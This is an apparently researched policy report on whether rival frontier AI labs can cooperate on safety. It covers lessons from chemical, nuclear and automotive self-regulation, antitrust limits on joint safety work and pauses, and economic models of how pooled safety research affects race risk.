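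In 2005 the association began to require certification by outside auditors, the reform critics had wanted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. In an earlier paper on pollution, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that members' emissions were still higher than non-members', and that certification had not changed how fast they fell compared with non-members' emissions. Both studies may have missed a small effect, but outside audits did not transform the programme, perhaps because members could still choose their own targets.

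Responsible Care does seem to have helped its members' reputations. Barnett and King found that accidents at one chemical company did more financial harm to others in the industry after Bhopal, and that this harm lessened after the programme began. Members also received fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than other companies, according to *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018), an economic study of federal inspectors. Planned inspections are the only kind not triggered by a plant's recent performance, so they best show whether inspectors treated members differently.

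These findings are the best evidence of legitimacy cover in the four cases. Members were better protected from their rivals' accidents and were inspected less often, but their pollution improved no more than other companies' did. The lighter inspection may have been partly deserved, because inspectors were looking for dangers to workers, and it made sense to visit members less often if they really had fewer accidents.

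The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, says that outside auditors check nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions had fallen 45% since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2%, though 14% more facilities were reporting them. The association does not compare these figures with those of non-members, so they cannot show what the programme contributed.

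### Car makers' agreements on pollution controls

Responsible Care failed mostly by omission. Car makers were accused of the worse offense of cooperating to make their products dirtier than necessary.

American car makers began joint work on vehicle pollution in the 1950s, when Los Angeles had severe smog. Through the Automobile Manufacturers Association, they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging one another. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest companies, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install them only on dates they had all accepted.

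One of the government's allegations was that the companies had agreed to tell California regulators they could not install exhaust-cleaning devices before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers. Under state law, that approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own systems.

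The companies settled that October without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards, and required them to license certain patents to anyone for free. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the alleged pact had existed. The events in California are some evidence of a pact, but companies working separately may also have exaggerated how much time they needed.

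The European case is much clearer, because the companies admitted taking part. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had broken competition law between 2009 and 2014. Their diesel cars injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. More fluid generally meant cleaner exhaust, but it required a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

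At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on the size of their cars' fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and shared an understanding of how much fluid their cars would use on average. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had agreed not to compete by doing so. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

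Suppose a larger tank makes a car's exhaust cleaner but costs €50 and takes up space in the boot. Few buyers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust, so no company wants to be the only one to fit it. But if one does, regulators learn that it is practical and may require it of everyone. A pact not to exceed the legal minimum protects the companies from that risk, and the public breathes dirtier air as a result.

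The Commission accepted some of the cooperation, such as the companies' agreement on a standard filler neck for the tanks, which made refilling easier without limiting how clean a car could be. AI labs could similarly agree on a format for safety tests. It would be much more dangerous for them to agree to cap their testing, because without a cap, one lab might do more and show regulators what is possible.

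### Conditions for success

Four conditions help explain the different results. The table describes the nuclear body in about 2011 and Responsible Care before outside certification began in 2005.

| | Outside inspection | Penalty for weak members | Regulator in reserve | Safety and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Teams that include staff of other utilities | Peer pressure, higher premiums and sometimes lost jobs | The NRC can close a plant | Usually aligned, since shutdowns are expensive |
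| Drug-testing consortium | Regulators review the pooled data | None, but regulators can reject a weak test | Regulators decide which drugs may reach patients | Aligned, since companies save by dropping toxic drugs early |
| Responsible Care | None required | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Government inspectors, with no role in enforcing the codes | Aligned on accidents, much less so on pollution |
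| Car makers' cooperation | None | None | Competition authorities, who acted years later | Opposed, since cleaner cars cost more |

There are too few cases here to show how much each condition matters. INPO had all four, so its success could be due mainly to one of them. King and Lenox also mention that INPO had far fewer members than the chemical programme, which makes it easier to notice a company that is not doing its share. There are even fewer frontier labs, so they resemble the utilities on this point.

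Outside inspection seems necessary but not sufficient. Responsible Care's auditors made little measurable difference, and King and Lenox argue that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know the business but do not belong to the trade association. INPO's inspectors were informed, but many worked for its members. This was less of a problem because each utility stood to lose from a bad plant elsewhere, and the NRC could do its own checks. OpenAI's outside assessors are more independent of the industry than INPO's inspectors were, but OpenAI decides how much they may see.

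Safety bodies can penalize members without fining them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could not fine anyone, but it could embarrass a chief executive in front of 25 others at a private meeting, and the insurer could make a bad plant more expensive to run. The Frontier Model Forum could copy the private meeting at almost no cost. Once a year, its six members could hear an inspector's grade for each lab's safety work, and the head of the lab with the worst grade would have to explain it. The labs would first have to let someone inspect them, and their chief executives would have to sit on the Forum's board, where others now represent them.

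Even then, an embarrassed lab could carry on as before if no one else had power over it. King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and usually have impartial outsiders check compliance. The government also has to hold companies responsible. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, places primary responsibility for safety on the plant's licence holder. FINRA also has government backing, but SAFA, as planned, would not, so in this respect it would be more like Responsible Care than INPO.

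The conflict between safety and profit is likely to be the hardest condition for AI labs to change, especially when safety means delaying a powerful model. King and Lenox point out that regulation reduced economic competition among nuclear utilities. Most were local monopolies when INPO started, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but seldom lost customers to another utility. An AI lab that delays a model for a month may lose customers to a rival that releases one.

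## What does competition law let rival labs do together?

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, lets rival labs do most kinds of safety work together. It becomes a serious obstacle when they agree to hold something back, as Europe's diesel car makers did. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would ban ordinary contracts, since a company that promises its chips to one lab can't sell them to another. Courts therefore enforce the ban only against unreasonable restraints.

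### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", whatever the companies' reasons for making them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Even well-meaning labs might break this rule. In Felstead's example, two labs agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can afford to keep testing them. That is price-fixing, and the labs' reason for it would not be a defence.

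Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the ways an agreement harms competition against the ways it helps. Suppose four labs write a common jailbreak test and a start-up sues because the test favours the labs' own models. The start-up first has to show that the test harms competition. The labs can answer that the test lets customers compare models, which makes the market more competitive. The start-up can reply that the labs could have achieved this with less harm by letting outsiders help write the test.

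Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A lab that delays a model without any agreement with its rivals does not violate it, even if they then do the same. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all sue over an illegal agreement. So can customers and competitors, who can recover three times their losses.

### The research act of 1984

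Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, after companies complained that the threat of antitrust lawsuits was holding back joint research. It extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. The act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, but it does not exempt anyone from antitrust law.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, members of a joint research venture can limit their antitrust liability by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. Anyone who later sues over the work they described can then recover only actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Members may also recover their legal fees if they defeat a frivolous lawsuit.

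Joint safety research fits the act well. Felstead cites the act's reference to the "testing of models", though in 1984 "models" meant prototypes. The act also covers experiments and the exchange of research information, which is enough to include joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Felstead notes that the guarantee applies only to people making or carrying out a contract, so labs that cooperate informally may not get it.

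The 2004 extension protects standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, and the planned standards authority, SAFA, might not qualify because three labs would run it. Even if it did, the extension would not cover the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

### Advance advice from the government

Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. A favourable letter states only the department's present intentions, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Felstead suggests that labs had not asked for one partly because a refusal to answer would increase their uncertainty. The department also publishes these requests, so a lab would have to describe its plan publicly.

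The two agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaborations in December 2024 and do not seem to have finished a replacement by December 2026. They began asking for views on one in February 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines, issued in 2000, had "safety zones" inside which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered research ventures that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. These zones would have been little help to a venture of all the leading labs, because few comparable rivals would remain outside it.

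### The European equivalent

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation exempts many research agreements in advance, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Above that, they must assess for themselves whether they meet the treaty's conditions. Even at or below 25%, they generally lose the advance exemption if they agree to limit output.

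In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the labs to discuss how the EU could support efforts to "pace the frontier", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). She does not seem to have offered them a waiver.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

The table orders five kinds of cooperation from least to most legal risk in the United States.

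| Cooperation | Main legal concern | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Almost none, since rivals learn only what everyone learns | Lawful |
| Exchanging threat data | Labs might also exchange prices, release dates or customer details | Lawful if they keep to technical threats |
| Testing one another's models | Testers might learn a rival's commercial plans | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
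| Setting common release standards | The standards might shut out smaller companies or delay products | Depends on who writes them and whether they bind |
| Agreeing to delay training or release | The agreement restricts output | Possibly condemned outright, and hard to defend in any case |

Competition law most clearly permits labs to share threat data. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. In 2015 Congress exempted companies that exchange cyber threat indicators, but the exemption expires unless Congress renews it. A warning about a jailbreak used for hacking might qualify, but a warning that a model can help make a biological virus probably would not. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to extend the same protection to all frontier model risks. Felstead supports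 the bill, but it covers exchanging information and assistance, so it would not protect a promise to delay a model.

Some information about threats is also commercial. Labs that exchange details of accounts they suspect of copying their models are sharing information about customers, and an agreement to turn those customers away could look like a boycott. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was asked about the labs' cooperation against copying. He would not discuss it specifically but said it was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

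A lab learns little about a rival's plans from a joint test of released models, such as the 2025 exercise. Testing an unreleased model reveals more, because a rival that receives the model in March, for example, can guess that it will launch in April. Labs could limit this risk by keeping the testers separate from their product staff.

Using an intermediary also helps, but it doesn't make every exchange lawful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos that had allegedly fed non-public room prices and occupancy figures into the same pricing software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The judges found it plausible that the casinos had an unlawful agreement, partly because each allegedly knew that its competitors were supplying data too. Safety test results are much less sensitive than prices,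 but a joint body wouldn't make it safe for labs to share everything.

Release standards are riskier because, as aicentral points out, a lab that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor can launch a model. Courts usually accept standards that companies are free to ignore. But if the labs promised not to release any model that failed SAFA's tests, they would in effect be agreeing in advance to delay some products. SAFA's legal risk would therefore grow with its power to bind its members.

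### Agreements to pause

Felstead examines the riskiest case using four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett (2023), in which labs stop work on a model and similar models after it fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause whenever any of them finds a dangerous model, they risk outright condemnation for restricting output.
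- If each lab instead signs with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, the effect on output is much the same. Felstead thinks the labs would at least have an argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Felstead bases his argument for the shared auditor partly on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to condemn college football's television rules outright. The Court reasoned that teams must agree on some rules to have a game to sell. This is a weak analogy for AI, because labs already sell models without agreeing on anything. The Court also found the television rules unlawful under the rule of reason.

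### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defence

Even if a court did not condemn the labs' pause outright, they would still have to justify it, and the natural justification is that competition was making them careless. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would get shoddy work that might endanger people using their buildings and bridges.

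The Court did not decide whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so anyone who thought competition harmful in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. It called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts could consider whether an agreement helped or harmed competition, but not whether competition was good.

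The usual argument for cooperation among AI labs is that each will cut corners on safety unless its rivals agree not to. This resembles the engineers' argument in *Professional Engineers*, and a judge following that case would probably refuse to weigh it, even if it is good reasoning about safety. A narrower agreement, such as a one-month pause after a failed test, would harm competition less but would need the same justification.

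Labs have a better case if they can show that their agreement improves the market. For example, a common test could show customers which models leak private data, which would help them choose. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1978 that some professional rules, such as a ban on deceptive bids, can promote competition. An agreement to delay a release is much harder to defend this way, because customers who want the new model have to wait.

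The ruling also weakens Felstead's remedy. He would amend the research act to cover temporary, reviewable pauses that respond to specific risks. A court could then no longer condemn such a pause outright, but it would still judge the pause by "all relevant factors affecting competition", and it might not count safety as one. Felstead doesn't discuss *Professional Engineers* or the act's exclusion of most agreements that restrict a member's other research. Congress would have to change that exclusion before labs could use the act to pause training. A law that specifically allowed such pauses would be simpler.

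Antitrust experts disagree about how far *Professional Engineers* reaches. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them whether labs that coordinate a slower rollout need special protection. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert thought the ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Others thought existing principles could handle genuine safety cooperation. Most opposed an exemption but saw some value in official guidance.

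### The dispute over an exemption in 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on labs to slow the development of more capable models. He wrote that the government did not have to join the labs' discussions but would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI supported much of the essay but said his company did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

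On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. The same day Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared they wanted protection from new competitors. Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

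Lehane and Amodei may both have been right, because they were describing slightly different activities. Labs can discuss how to detect a deceptive model without discussing when to release it. If they also discuss how fast each should develop new models, and then all slow down, a plaintiff could use that conversation as evidence of an agreement.

Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, was more welcoming than Ferguson. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He also said any frontier lab that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, an Argentine version of a Bloomberg report. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7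 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go far beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

Congress has considered a much narrower measure. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that a defence bill was said to include a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to give labs a limited exemption to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would make the Frontier Model Forum's warnings legally safer but would not permit a joint delay. There is no sign that Congress had passed it by December 2026, or that either agency had issued a waiver or new AI guidance.

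On 18 September, four subscribers to the labs' products filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They cited Amodei's essay and the public support it received that day from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis. The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

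The subscribers will have to show that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult because the executives announced no shared limit or schedule. They will also have to show that they lost something. The Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed claims by Google users who had no evidence that they would have had better search engines without Google's alleged misconduct. AI subscribers may have similar trouble proving that a better model would have reached them sooner. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could discourage cooperation, because the labs still have to pay lawyers.

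### Is the law an obstacle or an excuse?

Critics of the labs think the legal problem is mostly an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is less critical of the labs but agrees, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

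The labs' conduct mostly supports the critics. Without an exemption, they had already exchanged warnings through the Forum, under its antitrust protocols, and tested each other's released models. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action is keeping labs from deeper cooperation, and quotes Anthropic's 2024 requests for clearer rules, but he does not identify a project that a lab dropped for this reason. Labs could have asked for a business review letter at any time. Their lawyers may have had good reasons for advising against it, but a company's claim that it needs clarity would be more convincing if it had asked for a letter.

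Competition law is a real obstacle when labs want to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output, and that the research act gives only partial protection. Guidance wouldn't remove the risk, because subscribers could sue even if the agencies promised not to. The closest thing to an existing waiver is a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further work, and there is no report that the administration has considered using it for AI.

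Labs can still slow down separately. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and it needed nobody's permission. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers, which is why Amodei wanted coordination.

Rival labs can also campaign together for a law that slows everyone down, because American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The subscribers' lawyers count a July statement by senior lab employees as an early sign of the alleged conspiracy. In it, the employees acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. That request was probably one of the legally safest things they could have done together, but it was unlikely to succeed soon because President Trump opposed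 restrictions on AI.

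## Does pooled safety research make a race safer?

Competition law lets rival labs pool most kinds of safety research, but pooling might not make the race safer. The labs might do less research together than they would have done separately, or use what they learn to build dangerous models faster.

### When rivals do more research together

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when two competing firms do more research by planning it together. The firms make the same product. Each chooses how much research to do, which lowers its cost of making one unit, and then how many units to sell. A share β of each firm's cost reduction spills over to its rival. If β is 0.2, research that cuts one firm's unit cost by $1 cuts its rival's by 20 cents. Research has diminishing returns, so each extra unit of it costs more than the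 last.

Let D be the price at which nobody would buy (the demand intercept) minus the initial unit cost. Let b be how steeply the price falls as the firms sell more, and let γ set the cost of research. If each firm chooses its research alone, it does

x = D(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If the firms choose their research together but go on competing for customers, each does

x = D(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

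The table shows the results for D = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Share that spills over (β) | Research per firm, chosen alone | Research per firm, chosen together | Profit per firm, research chosen alone | Profit per firm, research chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

A firm's research makes it a tougher competitor, which reduces its rival's sales, but it also lowers the rival's costs. These effects cancel out when β is 0.5. Below 0.5, research hurts the rival on balance, and firms that plan together take that harm into account and do less research. Above 0.5, research helps the rival on balance. A firm working alone ignores this benefit and does too little, so firms that plan together do more.

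Cooperation raises the firms' profits whether it increases or reduces research, so a lab's eagerness to join a research body is no evidence that the body will increase research.

The share of research that spills over also depends on how firms work together. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that pre-competitive research spills over more than work on a specific product. They gave integrated laboratories as an example of β = 1, where each firm learns and uses everything the other finds.

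But sharing results without agreeing on budgets can lower costs less than working separately does. With the same numbers, two firms that work separately at β = 0.2 each lower their unit cost by 3.16. If they share every result but still set their own budgets, each cuts its research from 2.63 to 1.43, and each firm's unit cost falls by only 2.86. If they share everything and set their budgets together, each does 4 units of research and lowers its unit cost by 8. The Frontier Model Forum is closer to sharing without joint budgets, since its members exchange jailbreaks and guidance but do not agree on how much each will spend on safety.

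*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* extends the model to firms that do joint and private research at the same time. It concludes that the two reinforce each other, because what firms learn together also helps their private projects. Irwin and Klenow's estimates for SEMATECH, though imprecise, suggest that its members instead cut their own research spending.

### Why safety research differs

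The two firms in this model compete on cost, so each can lose when the other becomes more efficient. But an AI lab usually gains when its rival's models become safer, because an accident at one lab can hurt them all. Planning safety research together should therefore lead labs to do more of it, even when they can use little of each other's work. The main exception is safety work that also improves the product, as RLHF did, because a rival's better product still takes away customers.

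Safety research may also fail to benefit the public the way cheaper production benefits customers. When the two firms choose their research together at β = 0.8, their costs fall and their total sales rise from 8.8 to 10.4. Labs that can avoid accidents more easily may likewise build more capable models, which makes accidents more likely. More safety research could therefore reduce risk, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on how the labs respond.

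### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

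A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team wins one time in n, and whenever it does, the chance of a disaster is now higher by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

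s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n).

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 to 1, without knowing any team's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is 1 − s for the winning team. In equilibrium, each team chooses s = μ/(ne), where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, n is the number of teams, and e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. If μ/(ne) is at least 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose full safety.

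Armstrong and colleagues did not model shared safety research, but it is easy to add. Suppose a shared method halves the score that a team gives up for each unit of safety. This has the same effect as doubling μ. The two teams then choose full safety even at e = 1, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls from 80% to 60%. Pooling always helps in this model, but only because each team's capability is fixed, so a team that saves effort on safety cannot use it to build a more powerful system.

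### How a safer technology can raise the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) removes that limit. In their model, which they marked as preliminary, two rival states learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each state can wait until it knows more, deploy a weak version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two rivals alike and leave each worse off than if it had lost.

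In one example, enmity is low (0.3), the weak version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt, and one state is ahead. The table shows the safest behaviour that neither side has a reason to abandon.

| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weak version |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the weak version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the powerful version |
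| Below about 17% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage |

If researchers bring the risk of each deployment down from just above 17% to just below it, the laggard stops waiting and the leader stops holding back, so the total risk jumps even though each deployment is slightly safer. Once both sides are deploying their most powerful versions, any further improvement lowers the total risk. Safety research can therefore be harmful when it lowers the risk enough to end both sides' caution but not much further.

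Suppose each release of a more capable model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and labs would make four releases over some period. If pooled research halves the chance to 0.5% and the labs respond by releasing more often, this risk compensation would cancel the benefit at about eight releases over the same period.

| Risk per release | Number of releases | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 3.9% |
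| 0.5% | 6 | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 4.9% |

The labs would have to double their number of releases to cancel the benefit. But later models are more capable and may be riskier. If the fifth and sixth releases carry a 1.5% risk each despite the pooled research, the total risk over six releases is 4.9%, which is higher than before.

Pooled research looks better if the labs would eventually make ten releases anyway. Ten releases at the old rate carry a total risk of 9.6%, so halving the rate is a clear gain, and the labs' response only makes the releases come sooner. Earlier releases could still be more dangerous, because researchers and governments would have less time to prepare for each one.

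Competition isn't necessary for risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a model of a single lab that chooses a level of capability C after outsiders have done an amount of safety work S. The chance of surviving is e^(−C/S), and the lab maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

where k is how much better the lab considers life without its AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k. If k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If outsiders double their safety work to 4, the lab raises C to 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. Safety work has in effect made capability cheaper, and the lab buys so much more of it that everybody ends up less safe.

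The result depends heavily on the lab being free to increase C as much as it likes. If a shortage of chips keeps C at 1, doubling the safety work raises the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. The post compares this with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once planes were safe enough for most people to fly, further safety work cut crashes, because passengers gain little from more reckless flying.

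### When labs cannot or will not speed up

A lab that already develops models as fast as it can cannot respond to safety research by speeding up. A commenter on the post argued that AI labs were not holding back much on safety grounds, so safety work was straightforwardly good. The post's author mostly agreed about the present but thought labs had a good chance of showing more restraint as their models became more dangerous. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that labs have begun to do so, which makes risk compensation a more serious concern than it was.

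Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model by Stafford, Trager, Dafoe and two others, in which safety improvements always reduce risk once companies are close to the limit of what they can build. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be near that limit. Pooled research may therefore do the most good among reckless labs, while careful labs may use it to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

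Critics of joint safety bodies can argue that labs already race as fast as possible or that pooled research will make them race faster, but not both, because a lab already at full speed cannot speed up much.

Modeling Cooperation also thinks that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that in practice the breakthrough is highly unlikely to increase total risk. In its model, total risk rises only if the breakthrough works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race.

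A leader can also use its lead to take more precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3. If it took more precautions, the runner-up might overtake it by taking none. A shared method that halves how much safety slows a team lets the same lead support a level of 0.6, even if the leader is no more willing to slow down.

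Laggards may benefit most from shared safety methods. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race, where someone far behind gives up but someone slightly closer knows that cutting a corner might win it. When rivals are very hostile and the laggard's older technology could win, the laggard will deploy it unless the danger is very great. Making that technology safer usually reduces the risk if the laggard is already willing to deploy it. Helping the laggard catch up can also reduce the risk, because it can then reach the same performance more safely.

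Helping a lagging rival is less wise when enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning. In those cases the laggard waits, and it becomes more dangerous as it catches up. Commercial labs probably have less to fear from losing than hostile states do, so they are closer to the cases where small safety improvements can backfire.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it cuts the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states use it instead. AI labs could easily take the second approach by pooling safety methods for models they will release anyway. Holding back a safety method is riskier, because a lab that goes ahead without it would lack protection it needs.

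*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but if the prize for leading is large, it works only when the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes. The closest equivalent in AI would be for labs to share a valuable method only with companies that accept limits on development. That would give up some of the benefit of sharing it with everyone.

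The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues for moving some effort from technical research to policy work. If safeguards use a lot of computing power, the cautious labs that adopt them fall behind. Safeguards that use less would let those labs compete for the lead, and enforced standards would slow their rivals too. Pooled research could help with both, by reducing the computing power safeguards need and by showing regulators what they can reasonably require.

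### Models of labs that can slow down

Economists returned to the subject in 2026 with models in which labs can change their speed in response to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or government preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, more slowly than a racing firm's capabilities. The firms are safe while both their capabilities stay at or below the threshold. If either firm exceeds it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits forever.

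In this case, a lab held back by safety limits can use better safety research to develop faster without taking more risk. If two firms each develop exactly as fast as the safety threshold allows, faster safety progress lets both speed up while the chance of disaster stays at zero.

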